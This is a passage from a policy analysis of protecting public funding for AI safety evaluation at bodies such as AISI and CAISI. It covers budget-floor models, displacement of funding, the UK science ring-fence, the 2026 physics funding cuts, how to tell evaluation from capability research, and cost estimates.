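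## What protection costs other research and whether it adds money

If the total budget is fixed, money reserved for evaluation comes out of research, whoever controls the evaluators. Officials cannot move it back in a year when research needs it more. The reserve may also not increase total funding for evaluation, because other funders can withdraw their own money once it arrives.

### Dividing a budget of 100

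Suppose an official divides a budget of 100 between evaluation, E, and research, R, and the value of the result is

w ln E + (1 − w) ln R

The weight w measures how much evaluation matters relative to research, and ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of money worth less than the one before. Under this formula, the best share for evaluation equals w, so if w is 0.3, the official should spend 30% of the budget on evaluation and 70% on research.

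Suppose officials act as if w were 0.1 and spend only 10 on evaluation. If the true weight is 0.3, the value of their split is 0.154 below the best available, which is as bad as losing 14% of the budget and dividing the rest perfectly. A floor of 25 would cut that loss to 0.006, equivalent to losing less than 1% of the budget. But if the officials were right about the weight, the floor would needlessly take 15 from research and reduce the value by 0.072, equivalent to losing about 7% of the budget.

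A legislature that sets a floor does not know which case it is in. The floor gains 0.147 if the officials are wrong and loses 0.072 if they are right, so on average it pays if the chance that they are wrong exceeds about one third. Lower floors have lower thresholds:

| Floor for evaluation | Loss if officials are right (w = 0.1) | Loss if officials are wrong (w = 0.3) | Floor pays if the chance they are wrong exceeds |
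|---|---|---|---|
| None (they choose 10) | 0 | 0.154 | – |
| 15 | 0.011 | 0.072 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 23% |
| 25 | 0.072 | 0.006 | 33% |
| 30 | 0.116 | 0 | 43% |

A floor of 15 brings more than half the benefit of a floor of 25, with about 15% of the loss to other research. Someone who only half believes that officials undervalue evaluation therefore has a reason to prefer a low floor to none. But these weights are invented, and if the true weight were 0.12, even a floor of 15 would do slightly more harm than good.

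The model also keeps the weight w fixed, although the need for evaluation changes. Suppose w is 0.1 in quiet years and 0.3 in years when a new AI system shows dangerous skills, and officials can tell which year they are in. Without a floor, they would spend 10 in the quiet years and 30 in the others, and lose nothing. A floor of 25 would never help these officials, because they already judge the need correctly, and it would cause a loss of 0.072 in every quiet year. A floor is useful when officials misjudge the need.

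Real budgets are less flexible than the one in the model, even without a floor. UKRI (2025) explains that by the start of a financial year, nearly all of that year's budget has been legally committed, advertised to applicants, or announced by ministers. An evaluation team also cannot triple in size for one year. So a floor takes away less freedom in practice than it does in the model, and without one, officials may struggle to find money quickly when a dangerous system appears.

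Treating research as a single budget is another simplification, because UKRI would have to cut particular programmes to fund AISI. Doubling AISI's £60 million a year at UKRI's expense would cost UKRI less than 1% of its £9.2 billion budget for 2026–27. But the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the part of UKRI that funds particle physics and astronomy, has £83 million that year for research proposed by applicants. If UKRI took the whole £60 million from there, the council would lose 72% of that funding.

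Some of the money in R also pays for mitigation, so a floor for evaluation could improve measurement of a hazard at the expense of controlling it. The model also assumes that evaluators can spend all the money they receive, but NIST obligated only 75% of its AI money in fiscal 2025.

### When other funders withdraw

The model has only one funder, so it cannot show displacement, the withdrawal of money already spent on a purpose once protected money for it arrives. If G is the protected sum and d is the share of it that other withdrawals offset, then

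additional spending = G(1 − d)

Suppose Parliament reserved £100 million a year for AISI, and ministers then withdrew the £60 million a year they had already planned to give it. The institute would gain £40 million, and d, the share of the reserved money offset by cuts to other evaluation funding, would be 0.6. If UKRI also stopped £10 million of its own grants for evaluation, d would be 0.7 and evaluation would gain £30 million.

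The cost to research depends on where the withdrawn money goes. If Parliament had taken the £100 million from research and ministers returned £60 million of it, research would lose £40 million. If ministers spent the £60 million on roads instead, research would lose the full £100 million.

Economists' usual objection to earmarking, as in the model, is that a fixed share stops a government from moving money to where it would do the most good. James Buchanan replied in a 1963 article on earmarked taxes that a general budget makes voters accept or reject a bundle of services, while an earmarked tax lets them decide how much they want of each. Both arguments assume that earmarking changes what the government spends. If officials would have spent more than the reserved sum anyway, they can use the reserved money to replace the same amount of ordinary funding, leaving the total unchanged.

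Most of the evidence comes from grants by one level of government to another. Researchers found that when a town receives a grant, much of the money stays with the council, which they called the flypaper effect because money sticks where it hits. In the standard theory, the council should cut local taxes and spend only a little more, because a grant should have the same effect as giving the money to residents, who would want to spend most of it privately. In a 1995 review, James Hines and Richard Thaler found that an extra dollar of residents' income typically raised local public spending by 5 to 10 cents, while an extra dollar of grants raised it by an estimated 25 cents or so to a full dollar. That would put d between zero and 0.75.

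Later work was less encouraging. Places that want a service also lobby for grants to pay for it and would have spent heavily on it anyway, so a simple comparison of spending across places overstates how much the grants add. In a 2002 study of American highway aid, Brian Knight tried to remove this bias by using differences in the political power of each state's members of Congress. He found that states cut their own highway spending by nearly a dollar for each federal dollar they received.

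Displacement can also take time. In a 2004 paper, Nora Gordon studied Title I, the federal programme for schools with many poor pupils. School spending at first rose by about as much as the grant, but within three years local governments had offset most of the increase by raising less money themselves. This happened even though federal law already required districts to use Title I money to supplement their own spending, not replace it. An evaluation of a new reserve after its first year could therefore miss displacement that happens later.

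Health aid to poor countries is an even clearer example of an offset. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2010 that for each dollar of health aid to a government, that government cut its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. At those rates, the effect of a protected £100 million on total spending would range from a £57 million increase to a £14 million fall. Less of the lottery money earmarked for American schools was offset. William Evans and Ping Zhang found in a 2007 study that each dollar raised school spending by at least 50 cents.

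There seems to be no estimate of d for AI evaluation. The schools and highways had local funders with large budgets they could withdraw, whereas AISI and CAISI each get nearly all their money from one government, which can still withdraw it. NIST already gives CAISI about $11 million, so a statutory floor of $10 million would add nothing today, though it might protect against a later cut. A floor of $28 million would add as much as $17 million, but less if other agencies that test AI cut their own spending because they thought CAISI's work was enough.

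### The British science ring-fence, 2010 to 2015

George Osborne, then Chancellor, announced in October 2010 that he would ring-fence £4.6 billion a year for science while cutting most other public spending. The ring-fence lasted the whole parliament, so its results are easier to judge than those of most others.

The figure depended on a new definition of "the science budget". CaSE's *Public Funding of UK Science and Engineering* (2011), a report by the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, sets out the change. The old budget had covered the seven research councils' day-to-day and capital spending. The new one dropped the capital and the councils' administrative costs. It added the research money that English universities receive by formula, and it brought all the day-to-day funding of the new UK Space Agency inside. The difference was large:

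| Planned spending, £ million in cash | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science budget, new definition | 4,575 | 4,576 | 4,577 | 4,577 | 4,576 |
| Science budget, old definition | 3,924 | 3,736 | 3,545 | 3,523 | 3,628 |
| Everything in either definition | 5,725 | 5,510 | 5,343 | 5,308 | 5,399 |

The previous government had planned £4,124 million for 2010–11 under the old definition. The budget that Osborne called protected would fall 12% from that figure over four years. CaSE told a parliamentary inquiry that the full effect was not clear until the government published detailed allocations in late December, two months after the announcement.

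The ring-fence did not stop money from moving between programmes within the protected total either. Between 2010–11 and 2011–12, the Space Agency's day-to-day funding rose by £42 million and the universities' formula funding fell by £69 million, while the total changed by £1 million. In 2014 the government added the Newton Fund, which pays for research partnerships with developing countries. CaSE (2015) found that the protected budget rose by only £130 million in cash over the parliament and that the Newton Fund accounted for much of the rise. Existing programmes therefore had almost the same cash as before.

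The BBC's *Q&A* on the announcement reported a Treasury estimate that inflation would cut the frozen budget by just under 10% in real terms over four years, while CaSE feared a cut of 14% or more. Prices rose more slowly than CaSE had expected. In 2015, it calculated that by the end of 2015–16 the protected budget would have fallen a cumulative £1 billion behind inflation, or about 4% of the money protected over the five years, although the annual gap was wider by the end.

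The government planned to cut capital spending, which was outside the ring-fence, by 40%, and investment fell in 2012–13. Ministers then began to announce new money for particular projects, and CaSE (2013) reported plans to raise science capital from £0.6 billion in 2012–13 to £1.1 billion in 2015–16. By the end of that year, capital would be only £41 million short of keeping up with inflation. Capital therefore did better over the five years than the protected funding, but nobody running a laboratory could have known in 2011 that it would. CaSE thought the uncertainty had done more harm than the cut, because universities could not plan new facilities or promise to maintain old ones.

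The ring-fence probably still helped. The budget inside it stayed flat in cash terms, while the environment department, whose research budget lay outside it, planned to cut that budget by about a fifth, from £210 million to £167 million. But the rule protected only the total, so ministers could change what it covered, and this continued to worry researchers. In 2015 the chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the science minister whether the government would keep the same funding streams inside the ring-fence, since it had moved some in and out before. After that year's spending review, the Business Secretary wrote that he had added no new organisations to the ring-fence, and the committee asked him whether he had added new programmes.

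A ring-fence for AI evaluation could repeat the mistake of leaving out capital. If it covered salaries but not computing power, a government could keep every evaluator employed but give them too few tokens to test the newest systems.

### Physics and the UKRI buckets

A dispute over British physics in 2026 shows how separating budgets can direct a cut towards people who did not cause it. UKRI now divides its money into four "buckets": curiosity-driven research, government priorities, support for innovative companies, and the skills and infrastructure that all three need. The science secretary told MPs in a letter that DSIT was applying the first three categories to the rest of its spending and across government (Kendall, 2025). None of them is for safety evaluation. UKRI describes its figures as a guide and plans to move some funding lines between buckets in 2027–28, so the buckets are not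 strictly ring-fenced.

STFC was badly placed for the change. It runs laboratories used by many sciences, pays Britain's subscriptions to international bodies such as the particle physics centre CERN, and funds university research in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics. According to Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come*, UKRI set the council's core budget at £835 million, rising to only £842 million by 2030, and told it to save £162 million against its forecast costs. Energy, foreign currency and salaries had become more expensive. Michele Dougherty, the council's head, told MPs in March that it had also taken on too many projects.

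The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records how this threatened university researchers. The council's share of the curiosity bucket had to pay for subscriptions, physics projects and university grants. The council could not cut the subscriptions, of which CERN's alone cost £175 million a year, and the projects were becoming more expensive. That left the grants to cut, which pay for many young researchers on short contracts. Dougherty asked physicists to describe what cuts of up to 30% would do to their programme. Jon Butterworth, a particle physicist at University College London, complained that rising laboratory costs were being passed on to the grants budget, which had not caused them.

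Meanwhile UKRI was planning to spend £1.6 billion on AI and £1.0 billion on quantum technology over four years. Many physicists could have done that work, and Dougherty hoped they would. But she did not control the money and UKRI had not yet invited applications, so physicists whose contracts were ending could not apply for it. The council did further damage by missing 31 January, the date by which theoretical physicists around the world settle their job offers. Simon Williams, a researcher at Durham, told MPs that a normal intake of about 30 had fallen to zero. By April UKRI had issued awards for about 20 posts.

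Physicists suspected that money had been diverted from their field to AI and quantum technology. Vallance (2026), the science minister, replied in a joint letter with UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, that nobody had weighed those investments against the physics programme, which draws mainly on the budget for curiosity-driven research. Chapman also denied that there had been a cut, telling the Public Accounts Committee that the research council's budget was flat and its costs were too high (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The committee's chair answered that a flat budget is a cut after inflation. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, countered with minutes in which the council's own advisers expected "a major shift of funding from curiosity-driven research to priority areas".

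UKRI's published figures fit both accounts. The curiosity bucket stays almost level, at £3.65 billion in 2026–27 and £3.64 billion in 2029–30, while annual spending on AI more than doubles from £244 million to £524 million. In an analysis, CaSE found it hard to tell whether research had lost money or UKRI had moved the same money to another bucket. Officials may never have compared a telescope with an AI programme, but once they had fixed the totals, growth in one bucket could not easily relieve the shortage in another.

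STFC's final decision, announced in July, was to cut the science budget for the three fields by 2.7% over four years, much less than the 30% that physicists had feared. It also kept Vallance's April promise to maintain the number of postdoctoral researchers at the 2025–26 level. Because the total budget was shrinking, protecting those posts meant that other parts of the programme had to absorb more of the savings. Times Higher Education's *Jodrell Bank loses funding as STFC details physics cuts* (2026) reports that the observatory lost £2.8 million and warned that it might close. Banks (2026), in *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, reports that several significant international projects were cancelled.

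UKRI had already withdrawn from a detector upgrade at CERN because about eight projects were competing for an infrastructure fund that could not pay for them all. In November, two Nobel laureates joined an appeal to restore the money, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI’s Cern funding withdrawal* (2026). Five days later, Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s ‘move fast and break things’ attitude ‘damaging system’* (2026) reported warnings of a "spiral of decline" in university physics. These complaints come from people who lost money and do not show that the AI programmes were a worse use of it.

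In the late 2000s Lord Drayson, then science minister, created partitions inside the council to stop other costs from consuming physicists' grants. Dougherty agreed in March that these partitions had eroded over time. A partition between grants and laboratories might have protected the grants as laboratory costs rose, whereas UKRI's new partitions separated physicists from the money that was growing. Evaluators would face a similar problem if a single protected budget had to cover both staff and long contracts for computing power, because the staff would be easier to cut. Staff at NIST's laboratories, which face a 14% cut while CAISI grows, might resent protection for CAISI as British physicists resent the AI programmes.

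### Keeping a floor from becoming a ceiling

Some people who want more evaluation might still oppose a funding floor because they think officials will treat the minimum as the full amount they owe. Once a number is in law, a finance director can point to it and refuse any request for more.

British foreign aid fits this pattern. Aid rose sharply in 2013 to reach the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income, and a 2015 act made the target a legal duty. Governments then spent almost exactly 0.7% every year until 2020. The target had raised spending, but afterwards governments had little reason to exceed it. In 2021 ministers cut aid to 0.5%, even though the act was still in force.

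AISI's experience suggests that a floor need not become a ceiling. Ministers added £120 million despite the published four-year plan. The plan was not a legal floor, but a minister looking for an excuse not to add money could have cited it. The model also suggests that the danger is easy to exaggerate. A floor that becomes a ceiling does harm only if officials would otherwise have spent more. If the true weight is 0.3 and a floor of 15 becomes a ceiling, the loss is 0.072, less than half the loss when officials choose 10.

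A scheduled review would make someone check whether the figure is still right. Annual reviews would bring back the contest that the floor was meant to end, while ten years between reviews would span several generations of AI systems. Three years is a reasonable compromise, since AISI's tests took about that long to progress from simple questions to full cyber ranges. What happens if legislators don't act matters as much as how often they review the floor. If the floor lapses without a renewal vote, opponents can end it by delaying that vote. A floor that continues until legislators change it may keep a poor figure in place through inattention, but it lets the evaluators keep their staff during the debate.

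Indexation, which automatically raises a sum in line with some measure, addresses the inflation that reduced the real value of the 2010 ring-fence. At the 2015 spending review the government promised to protect science in real terms, and the Cambridge physicist Athene Donald welcomed the change in comments archived by News Sniffer. But general inflation may be the wrong measure. CaSE warned in 2011 that the cut to science could reach 20% if research costs rose faster than other prices. A consumer price index would also miss AI evaluators' growing need for computing power. A percentage set-aside might match their needs more closely, although research spending can rise sharply without there being more to test.

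Indexing one item to inflation also leaves less for the others if the overall budget doesn't keep up. UKRI has promised that core formula funding for universities will rise with expected inflation, but the budget bucket that contains most of it is flat in cash terms. If Congress indexed CAISI's money inside a shrinking NIST account, the increases would come out of funding for chemistry and physics.

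A release clause would let reserved money return to research when evaluators do not need it. In the model, if a floor of 25 falls to 15 whenever a reviewer correctly finds that the weight is only 0.1, the loss from the floor in that case drops from 0.072 to 0.011. Evaluation still keeps the full 25 when it needs the money. A simpler clause would release any money that the evaluator had not committed within, say, 18 months.

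Under the simple version, a manager who controlled hiring and contracts could delay both until the deadline passed and then collect the money for his other laboratories. To prevent this, the clause could require the evaluator's director to agree that the money was not needed, or send unspent money to another evaluation body first. Title I's ban on replacing local money did not prevent displacement, so legislators would also need to set a baseline in the law, such as the host's spending on evaluation in the year before the reserve began, and have an auditor compare later spending with it for several years.

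## Telling safety evaluation apart from capability research

An auditor who compares evaluation spending with a baseline has to decide which projects count as evaluation. Many are easy to classify, but some help people both measure an AI system and improve it. A government could distinguish the two kinds of work by their stated purpose, their likely use, or whether AI developers would pay for them anyway.

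### Three tests and four projects

Under a purpose test, the auditor reads the proposal and work plan to judge what the researchers mainly want to find out. This takes little work, and the auditor can do it before the government spends any money. The test's weakness is that it relies on documents the applicant writes.

A use test depends on who will act on the results and whether they could use them to make AI more capable. Applicants have less control over the answer, but the auditor has to predict it. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, shows how difficult that can be. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) quotes the GPQA creators' hope that it would help people get truthful information from AI systems more capable than themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks, used GPQA as a measure of capability.

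The funding test would reserve public money for work that companies neglect. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) argues that companies fix failures that hurt their profits, such as bad customer service from a chatbot, but have less reason to pay for costly basic research on what models can do. But an auditor cannot observe what a company would have funded without public money, and a company could cut its own testing so that the public pays for it.

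A test of biological weapons knowledge is safety evaluation by both purpose and likely use, because it helps evaluators estimate how much a model could assist an attacker and a higher score has little commercial value. But leading developers already run such tests on their own models, so a literal reading of the funding criterion would exclude one of the clearest examples of safety evaluation. Developers cannot supply an independent result, because they are selling the model. The auditor should therefore ask whether developers would fund an independent test, rather than just any test.

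A general coding benchmark should fail all three tests. It measures how well models write software, developers use the scores to improve and advertise their products, and they have good reason to fund it themselves. But models that write good code may also be good at breaking into computers, so an applicant could present the same benchmark as an early warning of cyberattacks. The auditor could check whether the work plan includes a step for estimating risk from the coding score.

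Research on elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability, is harder to classify. Evaluators might do this by giving the model better instructions, more tools or more time. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, studied token allowances to stop testers from understating what models can do, but a company could use the same findings to get more work out of its product. Developers would fund much of this research themselves, though probably less of it on tasks they don't want their models to perform, such as planning an attack.

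Interpretability research is usually mitigation or basic science, so funding reserved for evaluation would exclude most of it. But a project that searched a particular model for signs of a hidden ability would qualify, because its purpose is evaluation. Interpretability findings could help evaluators detect deception or help engineers build a stronger model. Some AI companies have interpretability teams, but they may not fund as much of the work as the public needs.

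| Project | Stated purpose | Likely use | Would developers fund it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of biological weapons knowledge | Evaluation | Evaluation | Yes in-house, but not as an independent check |
| General coding benchmark | Capability | Mostly capability | Yes |
| Elicitation research | Evaluation | Both | Much of it |
| Interpretability research | Usually mitigation or basic science | Both | Some of it |

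The disagreement over elicitation matters most, because without elicitation a tester may declare a dangerous model harmless. The purpose test works best as the eligibility rule, since it's the only one an auditor can apply from documents available at the start. The other two are more useful for choosing among eligible projects. To make the purpose test harder to game, the auditor could look at what the researchers have promised to deliver. Elicitation research would count if the contract required the team to use the method in a safety test of a named system, but not if the team only had to publish a general technique.

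### The incentive to relabel

Once a government reserves money for evaluation, researchers and managers have a reason to describe other work as evaluation. NIST's budget request for fiscal 2027 would shrink its quantum and biotechnology programmes and expand CAISI. If Congress reserved CAISI's money, a biotechnology manager could save a project on AI-designed proteins by calling it biosecurity evaluation. There is no evidence that anyone at NIST has done this, but a manager could do so without lying, because such a project could have some bearing on biosecurity.

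Broad categories make it easier to relabel existing research as safety work. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research money into "security and assurance". His category includes tests for dangerous abilities, but also research on how AI systems learn and reason. An agency that already funds such research could reach 5% without starting any new tests.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They blame it on researchers who adapt grant applications to a funder's interests, companies that want to look responsible, and a habit of treating anything by a well-known safety team as safety research. They do not measure how common any of these is.

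### Nanotechnology projects that were not about risk

The US government had a similar problem counting research on the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at scales of about a billionth of a metre. For fiscal 2006, agencies reported spending $37.7 million of the $1.3 billion for nanotechnology on research mainly about risks to health, safety and the environment. No fund was reserved for risk research, so relabelling a project did not give anyone access to one.

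GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as risk research. These agencies accounted for 96% of the reported funding. Auditors independently read project abstracts and grant applications, then discussed doubtful cases with the agencies. They concluded that 22 projects, or 18%, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many of these were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Twenty of the 22 were National Science Foundation (NSF) projects.

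Until 2004 the government had a category for research on using nanotechnology to improve the environment. Officials then replaced the whole scheme and left no obvious place for projects already under way in that category, so managers classified them as risk research. The agencies also had no guidance on dividing a project that belonged in two categories. GAO did not accuse them of deliberately relabelling projects. The total for risk research also left out some projects that did study risk, including 15 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had paid for from its operating funds.

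GAO recommended that the White House science office issue better guidance. The office broadly agreed, but never issued any, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. A second audit, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), produced almost the same result:

| | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies reviewed | 5 | 7 |
| Projects reported as risk research | 119 | 236 |
| Projects GAO rejected or doubted | 22 (18%) | 43 (18%) |
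| Money reported for those agencies | $37.0 million | $91.4 million |
| Money GAO rejected or doubted | $6.5 million (18%) | $15.5 million (17%) |

The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the second audit included projects whose main purpose was unclear. But the agencies were using different rules. NSF officials said they counted projects with some relevance to risk, even though the definition required risk to be the main subject. The FDA and the federal institute for workplace safety research counted all their nanotechnology research because they saw protecting health as their mission. If NIST applied that reasoning to CAISI, all the centre's work would count as evaluation.

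Mislabelling does not seem to explain the growth in reported spending. Both the reported total and the amount GAO accepted as risk research rose about two and a half times between the audits, though the second audit covered two more agencies. But mislabelling would still reduce the amount that a funding floor protects. If 18% of a $28 million floor went to other work, evaluation would lose about $5 million. The loss could be larger than the nanotechnology figures suggest, because a ring-fence would add a financial reason to mislabel.

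### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Auditors might prefer a statistical test to reading project descriptions. Ren and colleagues tried one in 2024, using 26 chat models. They first collected the models' results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences among the models. If B is the table of scaled results and v is the list of weights, then

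capability score of model i = (Bv)ᵢ

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table. The researchers then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model. The correlation could range from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
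|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Less discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | More resistance to tricks that get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
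| WMDP, biology section | Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability or with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore improve its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and advertise the result as a safety improvement.

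The result for biological weapons shows why a ring-fence should not simply exclude tests that track capability. Without the reversed scoring, the benchmark's correlation with capability would be +87.5%, higher than TruthfulQA's. More capable models know more that could help an attacker, and a public evaluator needs to measure that knowledge. Ren and colleagues do not consider this benchmark prone to safetywashing, because a developer cannot improve the score just by making the model more capable. A low correlation does not prove that a test is useful, since random scores would also have one. The study offers no evidence on interpretability, which was excluded because it had no well-established benchmarks.

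Later studies also found weak links between capability and some measures of dangerous behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −0.44 for the first 21 models but only −0.16 for a group of 40. Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on which company built them. These results are compatible with the 2024 study, which found high correlations for moral knowledge but not for harmful tendencies.

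Recent work also raises doubts about what safety benchmarks measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability tend to rank models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often do not, even when they share a label. The researchers caution that the tests may be sound and may disagree because the concepts have several parts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 68% of the benchmarks it reviewed test only a single exchange with a model, though many real uses involve several. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), benchmark scores influence government purchasing guidelines and pre-release testing, but researchers rarely check what the scores measure. Safety funding could therefore go to a poor test even if an auditor has correctly classified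 it as safety evaluation.

### Changing purposes within CAISI's budget

Even if no other laboratory takes the reserved money, the body that receives it can shift to other work. The 2027 request for CAISI includes clear safety work, such as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats. But NIST also justifies the increase as a way to promote innovation, American dominance and the worldwide adoption of American AI. Gates and Szakal list these aims before testing in their summary.

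The aims can support each other. A bank may be more willing to buy an American model if a competent evaluator has examined it, and tests of Chinese models can reveal real security risks. The aims conflict when an American model does badly, because a frank report could reduce its sales.

The request leaves CAISI largely free to change what it works on. Part of the money is also for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", and the rapid testing covers performance as well as security. The only target is a number of published reports, so a comparison of American and Chinese models at writing office software would count as much as a test for biological weapons knowledge, and CAISI could meet the target without publishing any reports on dangerous capabilities.

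A purpose test based on NIST's own justification would not detect this change, because the justification includes innovation as a purpose. Congress would have to reserve the money for safety evaluation alone and define that term in the law. NIST could then report the number of safety tests separately from its general performance comparisons.

### Shared methods and staff

Evaluators have good reason to object to a strict boundary between safety evaluation and capability research. To find out whether a model can break into a network, they may have to build an agent around it, give it tools and improve its instructions, much as a developer would. If reserved money could not pay for anything that might improve a model, evaluators would have to give up this work, known as elicitation. Their tests could then underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the model.

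A strict boundary would also be awkward for staff. CAISI's planned posts include nine research scientists and research engineers alongside five evaluation scientists. The same person might develop a general method for one project and use it in a safety test for the next. Dividing each week between research and evaluation would take time from a small team, and good researchers might avoid a job that barred them from general research. Nobody seems to have measured how much a strict boundary would lower the quality of the work.

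Safety and performance sometimes cannot be separated. In GAO's second audit, the US health department pointed out that drug regulators must evaluate safety and effectiveness in relation to each other, so research on either can bear on both. Similarly, an AI model that refused every question about biology would be safe from one kind of misuse but useless to a doctor, so an evaluator needs to measure both what a safeguard blocks and what it still allows.

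A mixed category would allow for such work. In the nanotechnology programme, NSF and NIST counted only part of a mixed project as risk research, while the National Institutes of Health did not allow projects to be split. One rule for all agencies would make their totals comparable. Mixed projects could count at half their cost, for instance. With a $28 million floor, NIST could then comply by spending $20 million on clear safety evaluation and $16 million on mixed work. Congress could also limit how much of the floor mixed projects may fill, to stop managers from putting everything in that category. If the limit were a quarter, or $7 million, NIST would be $1 million short.

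Published project lists would let outsiders question these classifications. Nanotechnology agencies normally gave the White House budget office only their totals, so GAO had to request details of individual projects. CAISI could publish each project's title, cost and category without revealing how to carry out an attack. It might need to withhold some sensitive titles, but an auditor with security clearance could still check them.

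Regular audits seem practical, since GAO completed its first nanotechnology review in about eight months and CAISI is a much smaller programme. But the nanotechnology audits did not correct the agencies' reporting, because the agencies faced no penalty for errors. A ring-fence could require the host to repay misclassified money. If an auditor found that $5 million of CAISI's floor had paid for general research, NIST would have to add $5 million to the centre's evaluation budget the following year.

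## How much to protect and who should pay

The $28 million floor in these examples is close to the administration's request for CAISI ($27 million in the formal budget submission), but nobody has shown that either figure is the right amount to protect. Published proposals for spending on AI safety run from $26 million a year to more than a tenth of national consumption. They differ so much because some start from the work testers have to do, some from the share of AI research that ought to concern safety, and some from the harm AI might cause.

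### Costing the tasks

The most direct way to estimate the funding needed is to list the work, count the people it requires, and add the cost of computing and buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* does this for an enlarged centre called "CAISI+", which would test models, warn the President of emergencies, and pay for research on alignment and control. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the cost of the duties that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gives the existing centre. Representative Obernolte, the sponsor of H.R. 9363, told a House hearing that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop, but gave no breakdown.

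| Estimate | Cost per year | Set-up cost | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, "limited" | $26 million | None listed | Basic tests and standards |
| Institute for Progress, "equipped" | $84 million | None listed | All the duties in the AI Action Plan |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | Testing, emergency warnings, research, secure computing |
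| Obernolte | About $100 million | Not stated | Not stated |

Staff are the largest expense. The Institute for Progress assumes that each employee earns about $195,000 a year and costs about $350,000 in total. At that rate, the 80 to 150 technical staff in the CAISI+ proposal would cost between $28 million and $52.5 million a year. Extra technical staff therefore account for only about $25 million of the $88 million difference between the proposal's lowest and highest annual figures. The rest presumably pays for support staff, computing and security.

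Security is expensive because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. A government office holding a leading model's weights would attract foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists wants a facility that is cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist such spies. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one version of Llama 3.1, but protecting them to that standard would take new research and years of building. The Institute for Progress lists no such facility, so its $84 million figure and the federation's $155 million figure are for different centres.

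Its allowance for ordinary computing also looks low. At 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, it comes to about $5.7 million of the $84 million. AISI's suite of hacking exercises can use up to 18 billion tokens per model. If a million tokens cost $10, one full run would cost about $180,000, and the whole allowance would pay for about 32 runs a year, with nothing left for cyber ranges or biology. The Institute for Progress also expects a finished test to last for many years without a major update, which would free engineers for other work. But AISI expects its undefended cyber ranges to stop separating the strongest models soon, and if it is right, those engineers will have to build replacements.

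The $84 million, however, covers more than evaluation. Before support costs, it includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and shaping international standards, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. The first two items and a proportional share of the support costs add up to about $62 million. That total still includes some standards work that a strict definition of safety evaluation would exclude.

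Set-up costs need separate treatment because they make up between a quarter and a third of the $490 million to $1.05 billion that CAISI+ would cost over five years. A floor set at the same amount every year would be too low while the government was building the secure facility and too high afterwards. Congress could instead pay for construction with a single appropriation and apply the floor only to running costs.

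The Institute for Progress also calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same fraction of its government budget on it as Britain spends on AISI. But a test costs the same whatever the size of the government that pays for it, and the two bodies examine many of the same models.

### A third of AI research

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, recommends that large AI companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The figure reflects a judgment that safety should get funding comparable to capability, and is not based on cost estimates for specific tasks.

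Evaluation is a small part of what the third would buy. The paper's research agenda includes tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, and better methods of risk assessment. It also includes making models honest, robust and easier to understand, reducing bias, and building society's defences against AI-assisted attacks. Most of this is mitigation research. The US government spends roughly $3.3 billion a year on civilian AI research. A third of that would be $1.1 billion, and the most expensive version of CAISI+ would use 14% of it.

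A funder could also meet much of a one-third target without testing anything for dangerous capabilities. *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the National Science Foundation's support for trustworthy AI, finds that robustness receives about 6% of funding a year, privacy-preserving methods about 5%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. If those categories do not overlap, they total about 15%, nearly half of the target.

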